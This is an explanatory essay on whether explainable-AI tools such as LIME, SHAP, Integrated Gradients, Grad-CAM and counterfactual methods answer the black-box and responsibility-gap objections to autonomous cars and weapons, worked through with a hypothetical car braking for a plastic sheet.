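# Explainability tools and the black-box objection to autonomous systems

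## What the black-box objection says and how explanation tools are meant to answer it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some missile defences, and software agents that search, buy or write code for a user. Many of these systems contain models that engineers train on data instead of writing the rules themselves. The result is often a black box, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but do not understand how the system gets from one to the other. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, distinguishes two reasons. Sometimes the program has too many interconnected parts for a person to read through in practice, although it would be possible in principle. With deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units,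 the method itself may prevent people from understanding the system.

Critics argue that if nobody can say why an autonomous system acted as it did, nobody can properly answer for the harm it does, and putting it in charge of a car or a missile is irresponsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, trace the philosophical version of this objection to Andreas Matthias, who coined the phrase "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004. Matthias reasoned that blame requires knowledge and control, and that a machine that keeps learning takes both away from its makers and users. Society would then have to give up either the machines or the practice of blaming people for what the machines do.

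One reply is that autonomous systems are no longer fully black boxes, because the field of explainable AI has developed tools to help people understand a system's behaviour. Wood credits much of the field's visibility to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Whether this reply succeeds depends on who needs the explanation and when they need it.

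### Where the person stands

Writers on autonomy classify systems by the human's position relative to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and a person out of the loop has no part while the system runs.

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the national-security law site Lawfare, gives a weapon for each position. With a homing munition, the operator picks the target before launch and the weapon then tracks it unaided. A missile defence system finds incoming threats and engages them by itself, while an operator watches and can call it off. A loitering munition searches an area for a long time, selects a target and strikes it with no human involvement at all. (The homing munition falls outside the definition of an autonomous system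 given above, since a person has approved the strike. It is useful as a comparison.)

A person's position relative to the loop determines when they need an explanation. Someone in the loop needs it before approving an action and can, in principle, wait for it. Someone on the loop needs it while there is still time to intervene, which may be no time at all. If everyone is out of the loop, nobody is there to read an explanation until the system has finished.

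### A car brakes for a sheet of plastic

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h detects a sheet of plastic 25 m ahead. It brakes hard, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The driverless car's software calculates a braking score from the object's motion, how person-like its shape is, and its position in the lane. The car brakes when the score reaches 0.8.

At 50 km/h a car covers about 13.9 m a second, so without braking it would reach the sheet in 1.8 seconds. The decision window is the time between the first usable information and the last moment when a different action would still help, and it has to fit within those 1.8 seconds. The passenger may have a brake pedal and so count as being on the loop, but that would make little difference.

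Most of the tools in the debate produce post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate analysis run after the model has computed its decision and without changing the model. An explanation may be local, covering one decision ("the car braked mainly because the sheet was moving"), or global, covering the system's behaviour over many cases ("this car tends to brake for anything that moves in its lane, whatever the shape").

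People use the word "post-hoc" in two senses. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it, as above, for an explanation generated after the model has made its decision. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on systems that explain themselves, uses it for an explanation that comes after the event being explained, rather than before or during it. If that event is the braking, a post-hoc explanation in this second sense is late by definition. An explanation that is post-hoc in the first sense may still come in time, because software could compute the braking score, analyse it, and only then apply the brakes, provided the analysis was quick enough. Showing that such an explanation comes too late therefore requires evidence about speed, which is easy to overlook.

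### Three complaints under one name

People who call a system a black box may be making any of three complaints, and a tool that addresses one can leave the others unresolved.

The complaint may be that the mechanism is unknown. In the braking example, a passenger with this complaint wants to know which of the three inputs raised the score to 0.8. Explanation tools target this complaint most directly.

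The objection may also be that nobody can predict the system's behaviour. In this case, the passenger asks whether the car will do the same thing tomorrow for a carrier bag or a cardboard box. People can sometimes predict what a system will do without being able to explain it, and the reverse is also possible. Wood gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the radio signals of radar stations, mostly without any AI. He argues that soldiers who know when such a weapon works and when it fails can use it responsibly without being able to explain why it picks a given target. He also argues that explanations matter more to designers than to troops in the field. Conversely, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that people may be able to study a very complex system and understand it in principle even though nobody who designs, uses or regulates it can foresee what it will do.

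The last complaint is that nobody can justify the decision or answer for it. Suppose a tool correctly reports that motion and lane position pushed the score over the threshold. The driver of the vehicle behind can accept this and still ask why a car should brake that hard with traffic close behind it, and who chose 0.8 as the threshold. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that all such tools show which inputs influenced an output but leave open whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. A justification needs a standard from outside the model, and a person has to offer it, because the system can't justify its braking to an injured motorist by producing a score.

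### Active and passive responsibility

The complaint about answering for decisions depends on what responsibility involves. Participants in the debate use a distinction from engineering ethics between active responsibility, the duty to foresee and prevent harm, and passive responsibility, the duty to answer for harm done and to bear blame or liability for it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit the pair to a 1998 book by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about large organisations. Philosophers of technology then applied it to engineers. Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand divided failures of active responsibility into failures of obligation, where people do not see that they have a duty, and failures of virtue, where they see it but lack the ability or will to fulfil it. Udo Pesch argued that engineers often have no settled idea of their social role, and so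 no clear view of which values they are supposed to promote. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci extended the scheme to AI and derived four responsibility gaps from it.

Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, later drew a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, meaning a standard for judging how public officials behave, and accountability as a mechanism. This is separate from the distinction between active and passive responsibility, which apply before and after the harm respectively.

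People often confuse the parts of passive responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did, from blameworthiness, and holds that people owe an answer first and face blame only if the answer fails. Liability is separate from both, and *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of the field, treats it as a legal or financial matter. A manufacturer can owe the rear driver money even if no one at the company did anything blameworthy.

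In the braking example, the engineers who chose the threshold had an active responsibility to find out beforehand how the car reacts to harmless rubbish on the road. After the collision, somebody has a passive responsibility to tell the rear driver what happened and why the design was reasonable, or to admit that it wasn't.

### The reply: tools can say why the system acted

Salmanowitz's article is a clear early statement of the reply. She describes tools that list the factors that most influenced a decision and tools that highlight the decisive features in the raw data, and writes that "both of these mechanisms already exist". In her account, operators would run a weapon in simulation, read its explanations for what it did there, and then decide which tasks to delegate to it. If the weapon later failed to abort a mission it should have aborted, investigators could trace responsibility back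 to whoever made the delegation decision.

Written out with the steps that usually stay silent, the reply runs as follows.

- A1. Tools exist that can produce an account of why an autonomous system took a given action. (Empirical.)
- A2. The account is faithful: it reports what in fact produced the action. (Empirical.)
- A3. The people who need the account can get it and understand it. (Empirical.)
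- A4. If people have such an account of a system's actions, the system is no longer wholly a black box. (A matter of definition, and true if "black box" means an unknown mechanism.)
- A5. Part of what makes it wrong to rely on autonomous systems is that nobody can say why they act as they do. (Moral.)
- A6. So explanation tools dissolve part of the black-box objection. (Conclusion.)

A5 is the critics' own premise, so a defender of the tools can use it without arguing for it. The argument depends mainly on A2 and A3, which Salmanowitz does not claim to have established. She says that her whole discussion depends on the success of DARPA's programme and of similar private work, and that explainable AI will not by itself make autonomous weapons lawful.

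The word "part" in A6 also matters, because the argument as it stands addresses only the complaint about mechanism. Read that way, it is valid, and whether it succeeds is a question for experiment. To answer the complaint about prediction, it needs a further empirical premise, that the factors behind past decisions will also drive future ones. To answer the complaint about justification, it needs a further moral premise, that the factors the tool reports are good reasons for acting. The abstract of *Explanation, Justification, and Responsibility* (2023), a philosophy talk at the Stuttgart supercomputing centre HLRS, argues that the tools can help close responsibility gaps "insofar as" they let people predict, control and justify what a system does. That condition is much more demanding than being able to say why the car braked. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making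 Algorithms* (2022) is more reserved, holding that explainable systems are necessary for using decision-making algorithms responsibly but are not a panacea for the problems of responsibility.

### The rejoinder: explanations come too late

The rejoinder grants that the tools work and attacks their timing.

- B1. Explanation tools explain one decision at a time. (Empirical.)
- B2. Producing such an explanation and reading it properly is laborious. (Empirical.)
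- B3. Some decisions by autonomous systems take a fraction of a second. (Empirical.)
- B4. So nobody can use the explanation of such a decision before the action takes effect. (Inferred from B2 and B3.)
- B5. An explanation that arrives after the action can help people answer for harm but cannot help them foresee or prevent it. (Empirical, although it can pass for a definition.)
- B6. So for these decisions, explanations serve only passive responsibility. (Conclusion.)

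B1 is needed because if one explanation covered many cases, people could take their time studying it before the car left the depot, and the speed of the car's decisions would not matter.

B6 becomes a criticism only with a further moral premise, B7, which holds that passive responsibility is not enough to justify letting a system act alone where it can hurt people. Most critics would probably accept B7 at once, but passive responsibility still matters. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, draws on work by Kwik and van Engers on autonomous weapons to point out that an error by an unexplainable system may count as unforeseeable, which makes it hard to hold anybody legally accountable. If explanation tools can solve this problem, they make a substantial contribution even if B6 is true.

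No single author seems to hold the full rejoinder, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci come closest. They write that complex systems may be open to scrutiny, but perhaps only "after the fact", by a very select audience and over a long period, which doesn't enable the people involved to foresee or prevent a bad outcome. This is close to B6 and B2 combined, but the passage doesn't discuss split-second decisions. Their point is about who understands the system and when, so it would apply to a slow welfare office as well as to a fast car.

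The point about speed comes from other papers. *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution* (2021) describes an autonomous car that swerves suddenly, narrowly misses a cyclist and explains the swerve to its passengers later, and asks whether people should be content with explanations after the fact. It favors a machine that proposes a decision, gives its reasons and lets a human vet the decision first, though it notes that this is not always possible. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) describes how explanations can still be used after a crash, as forensic evidence that helps establish the chain of causes courts require before they assign liability. This supports the claim that late explanations serve passive responsibility, but not the claim that they serve only passive responsibility.

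That "only" rests on B5, which looks like the weakest premise of the set. An explanation that comes after the action does not have to come after the harm. In Salmanowitz's simulations every explanation follows the decision it explains, and all of them precede deployment. Nor does the use of an explanation end with the case it describes. A blog post by a researcher in the Dutch technical universities' federation, 4TU's *Responsible AI development, are explanations enough?*, gives the example of an engineer who notices that a self-driving car reads every stop sign as a speed sign. If she can find out what inside the model produces the mistake, she may be able to correct it directly instead of retraining the whole system and hoping. She is looking backward at errors in order to prevent the next one, which is active responsibility by any definition. (The post adds that a technical fix will not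 help an engineer who does not know what she ought to be changing.)

A defender of the rejoinder can fall back on B1. The engineer has explanations of the errors she has seen, but the sheet of plastic may be something nobody thought to put in the simulator. The dispute then shifts from milliseconds to whether any number of local explanations can tell her what the system will do in a case they don't cover.

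## Explaining one decision from its inputs

An engineer who wants to know why the car braked for the sheet of plastic would probably start with the software's inputs. Most popular explanation tools explain a decision in terms of its inputs. Some produce a feature attribution, which is a score for each input showing how much it contributed to one output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Both can misrepresent the model, so anyone who relies on premise A2, the claim that the account is faithful, has to check it for each tool.

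The braking example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the engineer can withhold any of the three inputs from the software and read the resulting braking score.

| Inputs the software has | Braking score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Motion | 0.20 |
| Shape | 0.30 |
| Lane position | 0.10 |
| Motion and shape | 0.70 |
| Motion and lane position | 0.30 |
| Shape and lane position | 0.40 |
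| All three | 0.90 |

Only the last row reaches the threshold of 0.8. The inputs also reinforce each other. Motion alone raises the score by 0.10 and shape alone raises it by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.60. This makes it hard to say how much of the final 0.90 comes from each input, and the tools divide it differently.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. Engineers use it to find out which inputs change the output near that case, and by how much.

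With a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out a random selection of them, runs the model on the altered picture and records the output. It repeats this thousands of times. It then fits a weighted sum of a few patches to the recorded outputs, counting the altered pictures that stay close to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

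$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the case, $g$ is a candidate simple model, $z$ is an altered case and $z'$ lists the parts of $x$ that survive in it. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

With only three inputs, the engineer can run all eight combinations instead of sampling at random. If she counts them equally, the best-fitting sum gives motion a weight of 0.30, shape 0.40 and lane position 0.10, with a constant of −0.025. For the actual case these add up to 0.775, although the true score was 0.90, so the simple model wrongly predicts that the car wouldn't have braked. If she narrows the neighbourhood to the actual case and the three cases with one input missing, the weights become 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, with a constant of −0.40, and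 the sum matches 0.90 exactly. The car is unchanged, so the weights differ only because she fitted the sum to a different set of cases.

A real model has too many inputs to try every combination, so the explanation also depends on which combinations are randomly sampled. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain, on top of any doubt about the model.

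LIME can still catch serious faults that an accuracy score doesn't reveal. Ribeiro's team trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it scored 94% on test posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

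The same team then removed many such words from the data and trained a second classifier. It was more accurate than the first on new web pages, at 69.0% against 57.3%, but looked worse on the original test posts, at 88.6% against 94.0%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared the two classifiers' explanations for a handful of documents and were good at picking the one trained on cleaned data. They did better when software chose documents whose explanations covered many important words than when it chose at random.

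This result weakens premise B1 of the rejoinder, which says that explanation tools explain one decision at a time. Each LIME explanation covers one decision, but people can use several to judge the model. But in this experiment, the documents came from the same collection that contained the fault. The workers could not have spotted a fault that appeared only in documents nobody had collected.

### Shapley values and SHAP

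Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. The inputs take the place of the players, and the rise in the model's output is the gain. The credit for input $i$, called its Shapley value, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

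where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The fraction looks forbidding, but the calculation amounts to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the output rises when input $i$ arrives, and taking the average. The braking example has six orders.

| Order of arrival | Motion adds | Shape adds | Lane position adds |
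|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, shape, lane | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Motion, lane, shape | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Shape, motion, lane | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Shape, lane, motion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lane, motion, shape | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lane, shape, motion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The three averages add up to 0.80, the rise from 0.10 with no inputs to 0.90 with all of them. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that an absent input gets no credit, and that if the model changes but still depends on an input at least as much as before, that input's credit doesn't fall. They prove that among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. These weights force the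 simple model to match the true output both with no inputs and with all of them.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP averages the model's output over values that the missing input might have taken. To save work, engineers often assume that the inputs vary independently, which can bring unrealistic combinations into the average. If person-shaped moving objects nearly always enter the road from the kerb, the average will still include scores for pedestrians who first appear in the middle of the lane.

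A bigger risk is misreading a correct result. Lane position was necessary for the braking, as were the other two inputs. If the engineer withholds lane position alone, the score drops to 0.70 and the car doesn't brake. But lane position has the smallest Shapley value, 0.10, so a reader would naturally conclude that it hardly mattered.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different outputs. The values 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 explain why the score was 0.90 instead of 0.10. If the engineer applies the same formula to the decision, counting braking as 1 and not braking as 0, each input gets exactly a third, since the car brakes only when it has all three. The driver behind wants to know why the car braked, so he needs the second calculation, and someone has to recognize this before running the tool.

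### Gradients and heatmaps

A camera image has too many pixels to withhold them in every combination. For a neural network, software can instead use little computation to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly.

A plain gradient fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting point to the actual case:

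$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network and $x'$ is the baseline, a neutral starting point that could be an all-black image if the input is a photograph. The credits add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual case and the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. An engineer therefore learns how each input contributed to that difference. A different baseline may give different credits.

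To try this on the braking example, let $m$, $s$ and $l$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the score be $0.10+0.10m+0.20s+0.30ms+0.10ml+0.10sl$, which reproduces all eight rows of the first table. Integrated Gradients gives 0.30 for $m$, 0.40 for $s$ and 0.10 for $l$, the same as SHAP. The plain gradient at the actual case gives 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, the same as LIME with the narrow neighbourhood.

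Integrated Gradients and SHAP don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, where the baselines are both 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the number that was 1, since it set the result, while the Shapley calculation gives each number half. They write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other. They still argue for Integrated Gradients, their own method, with proofs that only it satisfies certain requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness again under four other sets of requirements. Even a correct proof that a method follows from certain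 requirements doesn't show that an accident investigator should care about those requirements.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients to draw a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is a coloured overlay on the image marking the regions that mattered. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks. These pass small filters across an image and build up a stack of feature maps, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. For a label $c$ with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM calculates

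$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The first formula gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, equal to the average effect on the score of a small change at each of its $Z$ positions. The second adds the maps together using those weights, then applies the function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the regions that counted in favour of the label. The resulting map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks the team studied. For an image from the car's camera, it could show whether the score for "pedestrian" came from the part of the picture where the plastic was.

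In Selvaraju's photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for each label marks the animal it names. An older technique called guided backpropagation draws finer detail but gives nearly the same picture for both labels. Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the two maps to get a sharp image that still depends on the label, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. The combined method did badly in later tests.

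### What would have had to differ

A motorist who receives a list of credits still has to work out what they imply. A counterfactual explanation gives him a concrete alternative. The software searches for the case $x'$ that is as close as possible to the actual case $x$ while leading to a different decision:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{decision}(x')\neq\mathrm{decision}(x)$$

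where $d$ is some measure of distance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss such explanations in connection with European data protection law. They list three things people might do with them: understand a decision, contest it, or change what they do so as to get a different decision next time.

The braking example has three equally short counterfactuals, because withholding any one input prevents the braking. An engineer who prefers the one that changes the score least will choose lane position, which leaves it at 0.70, but she could defend other choices, and so could a manufacturer with an interest in the outcome. Withholding an input also differs from changing the world, because a sheet of plastic on a road always has some lane position. To find out whether the car would have braked for a sheet lying on the verge,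 the engineer has to run the software with that position, because the table of eight scores doesn't contain the answer.

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) make this kind of reasoning precise for whole systems. They take a crash from a driving simulator, delete some obstacles from the track, rerun the scene and check whether the car still crashes in the same way. They never look inside the neural network that steers the car.

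They define two kinds of explanation. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when everything else is gone, with no obstacle to spare. A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash, again with none to spare. If $V$ is the set of all obstacles and $O(S)=1$ means that the same crash happens with only the obstacles in $S$ on the track, then

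$$S\text{ is sufficient if } O(S)=1,\qquad N\text{ is necessary if } O(V\setminus N)=0$$

provided that no smaller set inside $S$ or $N$ would do.

Knowing which obstacles are enough to cause a crash doesn't necessarily show how to prevent it, though people tend to assume it does. In one of the paper's scenes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash. An engineer who wants more examples of a rare failure needs a sufficient set like this one. But removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two can't cause it by themselves. They form the necessary set, which an engineer needs in order to stop the failure from happening.

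Applied to the inputs of the braking example, these definitions give a plain answer. The only sufficient set is all three inputs, and each input alone is a necessary set. Yaacov and colleagues also use a measure called degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains the item in question. All three inputs score 1. (The word has no moral meaning here. A sheet of plastic can have a degree of responsibility of 1.)

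Finding these sets is slow because 19 obstacles have 524,288 possible subsets. The team's program first tries some random deletions and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then deletes obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the crash goes away, and puts back any that it didn't need to delete. The team tested the program on 12 track designs in a simple simulator called LiteRacer and three in the more realistic MetaDrive, with 100 crashes for each design and 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They did not let the program delete the obstacle that the car had hit, since that would make the task too easy.

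In every setting, the program needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search, though the size of the reduction varied a lot. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it took 76 runs instead of 301. On MetaDrive's curved track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 instead of 340.

The team then used the necessary sets to generate counterfactuals, moving only the obstacles that mattered until the car got through. They compared this method with random changes and DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past passes and failures. Within 400 runs, the new method and the random one found a safe variant every time in LiteRacer, while DeCaF sometimes failed. No method always succeeded in MetaDrive, but the new one succeeded most often. Its variants also stayed closer to the original scene in nearly every setting. On one narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was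 0.42 for the new method, 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. Each case took from 7 minutes to nearly half an hour.

A big advantage of this approach over the attribution methods is that every statement it produces comes from running the real controller. If the program reports that the crash goes away without obstacles 1 and 3, then it does go away in the simulator. But the result is only as accurate as the simulator, and the method assumes that the same scene always leads to the same outcome. It also doesn't explain why the network steered towards obstacle 6 at all.

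### Testing faithfulness

The obvious way to test an attribution method is to run it on a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro's team tested LIME this way on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any one text, and it found more than 90% of the words they used. But a model that simple can be understood without LIME, and for a large neural network there is no list of true reasons to compare against.

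Researchers have tested heatmaps by deleting the pixels they mark and checking whether the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered picture is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score might fall for that reason alone. They are also sceptical of checking whether the heatmap lands on the object. Their heatmap for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also marks the leaf under the butterfly, which could be correct because the network may have used the leaf.

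*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing them with random numbers erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that shows what the network was doing should change drastically.

The team took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original, by eye and with several similarity measures. They repeated the experiment on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and clothing.

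Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It gives pixels positive or negative scores depending on whether they counted for or against the label, and the ranking of these scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers. But the heatmap of a junco, a small bird, still looked like a junco after several more steps of randomization.

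In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks on them. Each network had to memorise the random label for each image. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

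The researchers compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which is standard image software that traces outlines without using a trained model. Its output closely resembles some of the heatmaps. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a heatmap will easily believe that the network recognised the bird by its outline, even when the network has random weights.

Later work makes these results less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both 2018 tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a car uses than image classifiers are. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image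 classifier built to show how much each patch of the picture contributes. When its developers randomised the weights, the heatmaps changed greatly, as they should.

Passing this test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, not that it represents their effect correctly. A heatmap with all its colours reversed would also pass.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) examined whether methods for explaining a prediction agree with each other. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often conflicted. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it.

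The team then ran four gradient-based methods, LIME and a version of SHAP on models for tables, text and images, and measured agreement between the methods in several ways. The simplest measure is the share of top-$k$ inputs that two methods have in common. A stricter one counts a shared input only if both methods give it the same rank.

On a classifier of news stories, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the strict measure, meaning that they ranked fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for a number of defendants, so inputs that one method ranked higher tended to be ranked lower by the other. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation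 of 0.001 across individual pixels.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the braking example, one version of LIME gives motion 0.50 and SHAP gives it 0.30, and both figures are correct for what they measure. But people treat them as rival answers to the same question and have no good way to choose between them. When Krishna's team showed conflicting explanations to practitioners and researchers, 86% of the responses amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

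The mathematical results are less favorable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, covers methods that are complete, in the sense given above, and linear, meaning that when two models are added together, so are their credits. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The paper proves that an input can get exactly the same credit in two models that behave in opposite ways close to the actual case. Someone who sees only the credit can then do no better than guess which of the two models she has.

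Suppose, for example, that the braking score depended only on the object's speed, and that it was 0.10 for an object at rest and 0.90 for the plastic sheet. Any complete method must then give speed a credit of 0.80, whether the score climbed steadily with speed or peaked at a lower speed and was falling by the time it reached 0.90. So the engineer can't learn from the credit whether a slightly slower sheet would have scored higher or lower.

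The theorem assumes that the model could be complicated enough to bend like this. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes this assumption but proves that ordinary attributions fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that giving credit to groups of inputs can work where giving credit to single inputs cannot.

The engineer can still find out whether a slower sheet would have changed the decision by rerunning the software with a slower sheet. The theorems count against inferring the answer from the credits, but they don't apply to methods that rerun the system, such as the one Yaacov and colleagues use.

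Two experiments with huskies show what a heatmap can and can't reveal. Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, and 10 said they would trust it. After the team added LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three students still trusted the classifier, and the number who suspected it was using snow rose from 12 to 25.

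The other husky example comes from a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and a leading critic of post-hoc explanation. She showed two nearly identical heatmaps of one husky photograph, one for the correct label and one for the label "flute". A heatmap exposes a fault when the network relies on the wrong part of the image, but it is little help when the network relies on the dog and still gets the label wrong.

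### The case for an approximate account

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that such explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. They are replying to Rudin, among others. They quote her argument that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", which would make the original unnecessary. She concludes that people should use inherently interpretable models for important decisions.

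Rudin's argument shows that an explanation must leave something out, but what remains can still be true. The Shapley values in the braking example are exact, even though nobody could reconstruct the eight scores from them. Premise A2 should therefore be read to mean only that an explanation is accurate about the particular thing it reports. However, Krishna's study suggests that users often don't know what that thing is.

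Hatherley and colleagues base their argument mostly on results. They cite a study by Senoner and others in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI system that provided heatmaps than with one that didn't. The heatmaps made them more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A study by Wang and Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway.

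Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence. In some experiments, explanations made people rely more on the machine, and in one, the human and the system jointly performed worse with explanations than without them. They suggest remedies such as making users wait 30 seconds, or form their own view, before they see the machine's answer.

The radiology result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge for herself whether there is a lesion, so a heatmap that points to the right place on the x-ray helps her even if the network reached its answer some other way. An investigator of the braking car, however, wants to know what caused the braking, and she has nothing comparable to a lesion that she can check for herself.

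A footnote in the same paper illustrates why this matters with a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of budget, when his real worry is what it would do to his own job. Lack of budget may be a good reason to reject it, but a colleague who finds the money will still be refused. An engineer who acts on an unfaithful explanation can waste time in the same way, by fixing the input the tool named and finding that the car still brakes.

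### Which black box the tools open

People make three complaints when they call a system a black box. These tools mainly address the complaint that the mechanism is unknown, and they address only part of it. A passenger can learn from a good attribution or counterfactual which inputs the braking depended on, but not how the network combined motion and shape into a score of 0.70.

Explanations of single decisions do less to answer the complaint that nobody can predict the system. Rerunning the software on altered cases reliably shows how it handles those cases, and Wang and Yin found that explanations can improve people's guesses about others. But the credit assigned to each input is, by itself, a poor guide to how the system will respond to the next object on the road.

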